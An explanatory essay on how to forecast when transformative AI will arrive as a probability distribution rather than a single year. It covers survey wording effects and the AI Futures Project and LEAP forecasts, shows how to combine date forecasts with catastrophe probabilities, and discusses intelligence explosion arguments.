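# Forecasting transformative AI without a fixed date, and assigning small probabilities to extreme outcomes

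## Transformative AI and the language of probability

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. Researchers, governments and investors try to forecast when it might arrive and what it might bring, including unprecedented outcomes such as human extinction. No known method can reliably predict the year it will arrive, but forecasters can offer probabilities instead. To use these, a reader needs to know which event each probability refers to and what a probability means for something that happens once or never.

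### What the terms cover

The term "transformative AI" took its present meaning at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that an AI system can meet in any of three ways. A system qualifies if it can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Finally, it qualifies if it is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes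 the main driver of such a transition. Karnofsky admitted that even this version was "far from precise".

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser writes that most people who encountered the definition pictured something too small. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the transition that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes brought by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Existing uses of AI can matter a good deal without causing a change on that scale. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of mass surveillance, which could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments without amounting to a new industrial revolution.

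Other forecasters use different thresholds. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the American research organisation RAND note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people often take the term to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. This is far more demanding than a doubling of the pace of science, so two forecasts of "transformative AI" may concern quite different events, and each has to state its definition.

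Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines both more concretely. It defines AGI as AI that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

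The terms AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do, whereas transformative AI describes a system's effect on the world. A system that designs and interprets experiments brilliantly but fails at most other jobs might transform civilisation without being AGI. An AGI might also have no transformative effect for years if regulators kept it inside one laboratory.

### Why vague boundaries are sometimes good enough

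In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Even on a single benchmark, a model's score can depend on the software used with it. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a system works out unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard connecting software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

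The term AGI is hard to apply partly because generality and intelligence are separate dimensions. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser explains that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner adds in a 2026 essay that AI abilities have turned out jagged, far above human level at some tasks and well below it at others. Had they risen evenly, AI would have met all the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time. She calls AGI a fuzzy cloud of related concepts. The term gave people a general direction when AI was far from meeting any of the definitions, but today's systems meet some and not others. She still considers superintelligence far enough away for that word to be useful.

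How much the vagueness matters depends on the question. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and argue that they need no exact threshold, because they want to know what lies between two widely separated regions of it. That seems right, since a doctor can discuss the effects of old age without deciding exactly when it begins. Vagueness matters much more in a dated forecast. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour.

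Two habits make forecasts clearer. One, from Toner, is to replace "AGI" with a concrete milestone, such as AI that carries out all AI research without human help. The other, from Sarma and colleagues, is to say which of three stages a forecast concerns: the first existence of a capability, its wide deployment, or its measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the lag may be shorter for AI.

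In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection to definitions by effect. They argue that an AI system's effects depend on how people build institutions and products around it, so nobody can tell on release day whether it will prove transformative. If they are right, a forecast of transformative AI is partly a forecast about society, and the forecaster may have to wait years after the decisive system appears to learn whether the forecast came true.

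### When, what follows, and what to do now

Arguments about advanced AI often run three questions together. An invented sentence of each kind shows the difference:

- When does a transition come? "AI able to do most office work will probably exist by 2045."
- What follows if it comes? "Once an AI can do a skilled researcher's job, its owner can run many copies of it, and research labour stops being scarce."
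- What should anyone do now? "A public office should fund a preparedness programme this year, because the programme will take years to build."

Changing 2045 to 2035 or 2075 would make the first sentence a different claim but would not affect the second. The second rests on the fact that people can copy a program together with everything it has learned, which Genewein and colleagues list among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. They wrote their study of what lies beyond AGI "independent of when humanity hits this milestone". Someone who rejects the second sentence has to dispute its content, and that dispute would be much the same in 2035 as in 2075. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the production of new findings is the bottleneck in science. If they are right, a large supply of cheap research labour would change less than the sentence suggests.

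An argument about the consequences of transformative AI holds regardless of when the AI arrives only to the extent that its premises do. The number of copies an owner can run, for example, depends on how much computing hardware exists by then, which varies with the year.

A complete answer to the question of when transformative AI will arrive also assigns some probability to its never arriving, which people tend to leave out. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a 2014 expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, includes this possibility by asking "when to expect it, if at all".

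A date alone does not determine what to do now. Karnofsky quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared work on preventing AI from "turning evil" to work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng's reason was that the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so far off that he did not know how to work on it productively. His argument depends mainly on that last claim, and a person could accept his timeline while thinking that useful work exists today. The decision also depends on values and available options. Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20% forecast gives a decision-maker little idea whether any particular action would change that probability, and that two people who accept identical forecasts may reasonably choose differently.

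### Probability as a degree of belief

Words such as "might" and "likely" don't stand for fixed probabilities. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified the unusually accurate predictors known as superforecasters, told a 2026 conference that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He suspects that experts prefer vague language because a high-status forecaster who gives a number has more to lose than to gain.

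A probability here is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0% (certainly not) to 100% (certainly). Someone who gives a 30% probability to rain tomorrow considers 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part I)* credits this view chiefly to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who mainly required that a person's beliefs be coherent. Suppose somebody gives 60% to rain and also 60% to no rain. They would pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, $1.20 in total, and collect exactly one dollar whether or not it rains. Coherence rules out such guaranteed losses, but two coherent people can still give 1% and 50% to the same event because coherence does not determine their initial beliefs.

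The example of a river town with a 1% chance of flooding in any given year is enough to introduce the remaining concepts.

| Concept | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | The chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not | 1% is odds of 1 to 99 |
| Hazard rate | The chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet | 1% a year until the first flood, or about 26% over 30 years |
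| Conditional probability | The probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens | If the river floods, the wall breaks with probability 20%; flood and break together have a chance of 1% × 20% = 0.2% a year |
| Expected value | The value of each outcome times its probability, added up | A broken wall costs $50 million, so the expected loss is 0.2% × $50 million = $100,000 a year |

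If the chance of a flood is 1% each year, the chance of thirty years without one is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood. This calculation assumes that the hazard rate stays at 1%, and there is little reason to expect a constant rate for a technology under rapid development.

Odds are convenient because, by Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies them. If a reading on an upstream gauge is three times as likely before a flood year as before a dry one, it raises the odds of a flood from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 2.9%.

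Conditional probabilities cause the most confusion in debates about AI. "A 5% chance of catastrophe" may mean 5% overall, or 5% if transformative AI arrives. If it means the second, and transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving in the period under discussion, then the chance that it arrives and a catastrophe follows is 2%.

Expected value is an average over possibilities. The town's expected loss from a broken wall is $100,000 a year, but in any actual year it will lose either nothing or $50 million. The average is useful for comparing the risk with the price of a stronger wall, although philosophers dispute whether it remains a good guide when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous.

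### What "1%" means for something that happens once or never

A 1% chance that the river floods in a given year means that, over many centuries of similar conditions, it would flood in about one year in a hundred. There is no comparable series of cases from which to calculate a frequency for the arrival of transformative AI, and nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

One way to interpret a small probability is to compare it with a draw from an urn. A forecaster who gives a one-off event a 1% probability is as confident that it will happen as that they would draw the only red ball from an urn of a hundred. For 0.1%, the urn holds a thousand balls. A bet that pays a dollar if the event happens doesn't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect, but the urn can be adapted. Suppose a machine will draw one ball and end the world if it is red, and a person can remove either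 this danger or the danger of extinction from AI, but not both. If they would be indifferent when one ball in a hundred is red, their probability of extinction from AI is 1%.

Forecasters who give a number can also be judged on their track record. They are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about one in a hundred of the many unrelated events they give 1% should happen. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was right. If an event given 1% doesn't happen, that is the expected result, but it would also have been the expected result had the forecast been 0.01% or 10%.

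A probability alone doesn't show how firmly its author holds it. Karnofsky addressed this by giving two lower bounds for the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, 10% "with moderate robustness" and 1% "with high robustness". He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support the first figure and highly confident that it would support the second.

Many readers will suspect that such figures are made up. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter argues that a probability is generally built from judgements and often doubtful assumptions, and is not an objective property of the world. Andrew Gelman, replying on his statistics blog in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), objected only to singling out probability. He argued that much the same is true of almost any mathematical model, and that people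 can still compare a model's predictions with reality and improve it where the two disagree. This defence works well for weather and elections, but the comparison is mostly unavailable for an event that has never happened, so readers have to judge the number more by the quality of the reasoning behind it.

### Whether catastrophe is improbable at all

The phrase "small probabilities of extreme outcomes" can presuppose that such outcomes are unlikely, which is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, which makes catastrophe the expected result of building it. Narayanan and Kapoor reach nearly the opposite view. In their *AI Snake Oil* essay, they distinguish a system's capability from the power people grant it, and conclude that humans can keep control at any level of capability. Their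 case depends on companies and governments withholding that power, which they expect commercial incentives and regulation to ensure. A reader who doubts this will assign catastrophe a higher probability than they do.

In a forecasting tournament that Sarma and colleagues describe, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate. A forecaster who assigns a small probability to an extreme outcome therefore has to argue for it, using a method that could also have produced a large one.

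## Forecasting an arrival date as a spread of years

Nobody can reliably predict the year transformative AI will arrive, so a forecast should spread probability over every year in which it might. Readers can then work out the probability they need for a decision, such as the chance that it arrives within ten years.

### The procedure

1. Fix a threshold that somebody could judge. The AI company Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, in terms too loose to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to supply a more exact definition, and then put the chance at about 6%.
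2. Give a probability for each period. Single years suit the near future, and decades will do further out.
3. Keep some probability for "much later" and for "never". A ban, a war or an obstacle that nobody has noticed could delay the event by a century or rule it out.
4. State the conditions. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had been unclear about whether they were forecasting what will happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They now forecast the second. To turn such a figure into an overall probability, suppose the chance by some date is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown has a 20% chance. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.
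5. Publish several percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival, the 50th is the median, and the stretch from the 10th to the 90th is the 80% interval. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's January 2030, about two years apart. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and October 2070, so a reader who saw only the medians would have missed most of the disagreement.
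6. Revise on a schedule and say what changed. A forecaster who revises only after dramatic news will miss the quieter evidence that nothing much has happened.

### A worked example

Suppose a public office is deciding whether to fund a preparedness programme for transformative AI, which it defines as AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress. It names a panel that will rule each December on whether AI has done so.

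The staff take two accounts seriously and can't decide between them, so they give each half the weight. On the fast account, present methods are nearly enough, and the hazard rate is 20% a year. On the slow account, something important is missing, and the rate is 2% a year. These rates are invented, but history can supply a starting point for real ones.

The chance that transformative AI arrives in the first year is half of 20% plus half of 2%, which is 11%. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is ½ × 0.8ⁿ + ½ × 0.98ⁿ.

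| Years elapsed | Chance that it has arrived | Chance of arrival in the next year, if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 38% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 54% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 66% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 82% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 93% | 2.0% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is the first, with an 11% chance of arrival that falls every year after. The median is in the ninth year, when the cumulative chance of arrival rises from 49% to 52%. The mean is 27.5 years, halfway between the average waits of 5 years at a 20% hazard and 50 years at 2%. The 80% interval runs from about 1 to 80 years. "Next year", "in nine years" and "in 27 years" are all accurate summaries of this forecast, but none of them conveys the full range of possible dates. The three figures differ so much because arrival can't come earlier than now but can come very late, which skews the distribution.

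The figures in the last column fall even though neither account changes. A year without transformative AI is somewhat surprising on the fast account and barely surprising on the slow one, so each such year multiplies the odds of the fast account against the slow one, initially 1 to 1, by 0.8/0.98. After ten such years, the fast account has only 12% of the weight, and the hazard has fallen from 11% to about 4%. The office's median wait has grown from about nine years at the outset to a further 29.

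The office simplifies by keeping both hazard rates constant. A forecaster who expects AI research to accelerate would have them rise for a while, which would move the most likely year from the first to a slightly later one. The office also assigns no probability to "never", since both of its accounts make arrival certain eventually. If it had assigned 10% to "never", the chance of arrival within ten years would drop from 54% to 48%, the median would move to the eleventh year, and there would be no mean.

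### The case for a broad forecast

The office mixed two accounts because its staff had no good reason to choose one over the other. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's survival, thinks almost everyone is in that position. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, he argued that people should adopt a broad distribution over arrival dates instead of asking whether timelines are short or long.

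Part of his evidence is the disagreement among informed people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that well-informed people whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to be right.

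Individual forecasts are also broader than the forecasters' reputations suggest. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. His probabilities by American presidential term were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Ord also found that every forecast in a set of leading forecasts collected by Epoch AI in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

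Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and he gives about a one in five chance that it arrives in the next five years.

Some of the disagreement Ord relies on may not be real, because Amodei and Erdil were describing different events. But there is also a reason to use a wider spread of years than the experts do. The average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within a five-year period, and forecasters whose views shift together by that much can also share the same error. One forecaster, commenting on the forum version of *Broad Timelines*, reported that deferring to other people made his distribution a bit wider, moved its median a bit later, and raised his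 probability for very early dates.

Ord suggests that mixing several experts' distributions is a reasonable option for a reader. This means averaging their probabilities year by year, as the office did, which gives a different result from averaging their dates. The median would fall in year 4 on the office's fast account alone and in year 35 on its slow account alone. Averaging those two dates gives about year 20, which is far too late on the fast account and much too early on the slow one.

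A broad forecast can also resolve some arguments. The office's figures give a 38% chance of arrival within five years, so a colleague who warns that it could come that soon and one who replies that it will probably take longer are both right. Ord thinks many public disputes about timelines are like this, with one side stressing the possibility of early arrival because so much depends on it and the other stressing what is most likely.

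### What happened to "2027"

Ord warns that people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. The best-documented case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. The year 2027 was the team's mode, and their medians were later. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

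| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner again | Slightly sooner again |

The group moved its dates later partly because it corrected its model and then built a new one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

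The move back came from data on the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures by how long the tasks take skilled humans. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had assumed that this length was doubling every 5.5 months and revised the figure to 4 months after new models kept up a faster trend. He was also impressed by the latest Claude model's coding ability.

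Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Several papers compared the old mode, 2027, with the median or a similar figure from the new forecast, which is misleading. In the office's example, a reporter who wrote "next year" one month, from the mode, and "in nine years" the next, from the median, would announce an eight-year delay in a forecast that had not changed. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, as the papers suggested, but only by about two and a half years. Commenting on a forum copy of the clarification, its author said the group had written to each publication and that the only one to answer denied any error.

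The forecasters are partly to blame, because they put a date in the scenario's title and didn't display their medians prominently. Scott Alexander, a co-author, summarised the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as a plain sequence of events, with an intelligence explosion in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. The group didn't add a note about modes and medians to the scenario until November 2025.

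Within 16 months, Kokotajlo's median moved more than two years later and then more than a year and a half earlier. His 80% interval from early 2026 contains all of those medians. Someone who had planned around the median year would have changed course repeatedly, which planning around the interval would have made largely unnecessary.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Forecast arrival dates changed again in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone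 than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo's figure for this had been 23% in August.

Both forecasts are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group is calling for a pause, so if governments or companies follow its advice and 2027 passes without transformative AI, the forecast won't have failed. Anyone grading it will first have to check whether such a slowdown took place.

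The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives several reasons for thinking that people have since updated too quickly. One is that METR's evidence is only about the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. They expect that step to depend on things that are slow to collect, such as data from other fields.

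He also doubts how much of the acceleration came from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule out that this explains much of the speed-up. His earlier calculation assumed that AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times faster. He now reckons that if this were true, the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount rather than go back from the latest AI to an older model. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

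The argument about computing power weakens the idea that AI is already speeding up its own progress, but progress was faster whatever the cause. Lifland and colleagues project a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 even if the recent pace continues without further acceleration. The argument about thresholds weakens their 35–65% estimate more, because that estimate depends on how quickly general ability follows from research ability. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% but expecting much broader abilities to follow quickly once one exists.

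The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts and superforecasters about AI, gives much later dates. For its eighth wave, held between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

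It is easy to quote 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI, but that is a misreading. The date applies only if AGI comes before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median falls in the later 2050s. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same people.)

The wording also makes the answer a forecast of what the panel will say. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the experts will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the organisers for a similar mistake on a different question. They asked what share of the panel would one day describe AI progress as rapid, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

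Most of the gap between the LEAP panel's dates and the AI Futures Project's looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The panel answered about six months before METR's report, which may account for some of the gap. LEAP's conditions on cost, commercial release and agreement might add some years, though hardly twenty. The ability required can't explain LEAP's later dates, because LEAP compares AI with the 90th percentile of professionals, a lower standard than the top experts the AI Futures Project uses.

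### How the wording of a question moves the answer

The largest survey of AI researchers allows a cleaner test, because its designers randomly assigned respondents to differently worded questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked half the researchers how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked the other half how likely this was within 10, 20 or 40 years.

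The two versions of the question should produce the same curve, but the 50% point was 17 years away when researchers were given fixed probabilities and 34 years away when they were given fixed years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates the raw answers by wording, and they show the conflict directly. The median researcher given fixed probabilities put the 50% point at 20 years, while the median researcher given fixed years put the probability by that date at only 30%.

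The same effect appeared in the 2016 edition of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that there was no clear guidance on which wording gives more accurate predictions, so it averages the answers to the two. The later surveys have also combined them, so the published medians are a compromise between two sets of answers that contradict each other.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even larger effect, and accounts for the 69-year gap mentioned earlier. The combined median was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations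 first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give later dates.

People who cite the survey tend to pick the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cited it and found seven that reported either date. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He recommends combining the two questions and quoting two points on the curve instead of a median year. In his analysis, the median expert sees a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These two points don't show how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

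These effects are large compared with the changes in forecasts that make news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the median for tasks moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities made a difference of 17 years. Wording can't explain the 13-year move, since both surveys used the same mix of questions. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the move reflects real learning or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

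Forecasters can test their own consistency by writing down the year by which they see a 50% chance of transformative AI and, on another day, the chance they see of it arriving within ten years. If the two answers don't fit on one probability curve, they have not yet settled on a forecast.

### Whether a broad forecast can be wrong

A full probability distribution commits a forecaster to much more than an interval does. An interval that runs from next year to the end of the century looks compatible with anything, and if forecasters publish nothing else, a critic may fairly suspect them of protecting themselves from ever being wrong. A distribution also states how likely arrival is within any given period. The office's distribution gives a 54% chance of arrival within ten years, whereas one spread evenly over the next thousand years would give 1%.

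A checkpoint provides evidence sooner because it is a nearer event, to which the forecaster gives a different probability under each account. Suppose the office chooses as its checkpoint an AI system that designs and runs a laboratory study without human help by the end of the first year. It gives this an 80% chance on the fast account and 20% on the slow one. If the checkpoint is met by then but transformative AI has not arrived, the fast account's weight rises from 50% to 77%, and the hazard for the second year is 16%. If neither has happened, the fast account's weight falls to 17%, and the hazard is 5%. These figures assume that the checkpoint matters only as a sign of which account is true. If staff still gave 16% after a miss, readers could see that they were ignoring their own forecast.

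The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, contained many dated predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, the estimate was about 75%. Kokotajlo used this result to forecast that, at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some predictions failed. For example, the scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but in August the group saw no sign of this.

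The METR report was a harsher test. In August 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group interpreted METR's report as showing that this had happened. The model failed on this three-month forecast even though its date ranges were decades wide for some of the forecasters. Lifland and colleagues accepted that the model had been wrong and looked for the fault, but reached no firm conclusion.

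LEAP's panel had a milder surprise. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. Todd (2026) found that most forecasters had also underestimated AI progress over the preceding 18 months (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

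A checkpoint can help show whose forecast is better only if the forecasters expect different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, so the benchmark results tested their views. But Lifland and Erdil differ largely over how strongly benchmark scores indicate progress towards human-level AI. High scores might bring Lifland's date forward and leave Erdil's unchanged, and both would be consistent. A forecaster with a late date therefore has to name some other early sign that would change their mind, such as AI doing well in a field where data are slow to collect.

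## Forecasting the consequences separately from the date

Forecasters who disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive can still compare their forecasts of its effects. They assume that it has arrived, forecast what follows, and account for the date at the end. Separating the two forecasts helps because they rely on mostly different evidence. Benchmark scores, for example, help predict the date but are of little use in predicting how a government would react. If someone asks only for "the chance of an AI catastrophe this century", two people may answer 1% and 10% without finding out whether they disagree about the date or about the danger.

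### Putting the two forecasts back together

To recombine the forecasts, divide the future into periods in which transformative AI might arrive. For each period, multiply the chance of arrival by the chance of the outcome given arrival in that period, then add up the results:

P(outcome) = Σ P(arrival in period *i*) × P(outcome | arrival in period *i*)

The public office from the previous section gives a 54% chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years. Its staff now estimate the chance of a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They put it at 4% if transformative AI arrives within ten years and 2% if it arrives later. These figures, like the dates, are invented.

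| Arrival | Chance of arrival then | Chance of catastrophe if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | 53.8% | 4% | 2.15% |
| Later | 46.2% | 2% | 0.92% |
| Total | 100% | | About 3.1% |

If the office also gave a 10% chance to "never", both products would shrink by a tenth and the total would be 2.8%.

Staff can mistakenly treat the date and the danger as independent by using one probability of catastrophe for every arrival date. If they picture an early arrival, they might use 4% throughout, which makes the total almost a third too high. If they use an intermediate value of 3%, the total is 3.0%, which is close to the correct figure, but early arrivals then account for only 54% of the risk instead of the correct 70%.

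An office that assumed independence would also keep its risk estimate at 3% when it got news about dates. The estimate should instead fall to 2% if ten years pass without transformative AI, and rise to 3.6% if new evidence raises the chance of arrival within ten years to 80%.

### Arguments that carry no date

Some of the best-known arguments about superintelligence address only what would happen if it were built. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to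 tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument doesn't depend on the year an ultraintelligent machine is built. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but this doesn't undermine the argument, because the forecast was never one of its premises. Good's abstract also claims that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". That claim does depend on dates, because "early" has to mean before whatever would otherwise destroy humanity.

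In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in steps. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
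4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers wrote that the precise values were not too important. Steps 2 and 3 are about the time between stages, so moving the first stage from 2030 to 2130 would not change them. Separately, Chalmers said he would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

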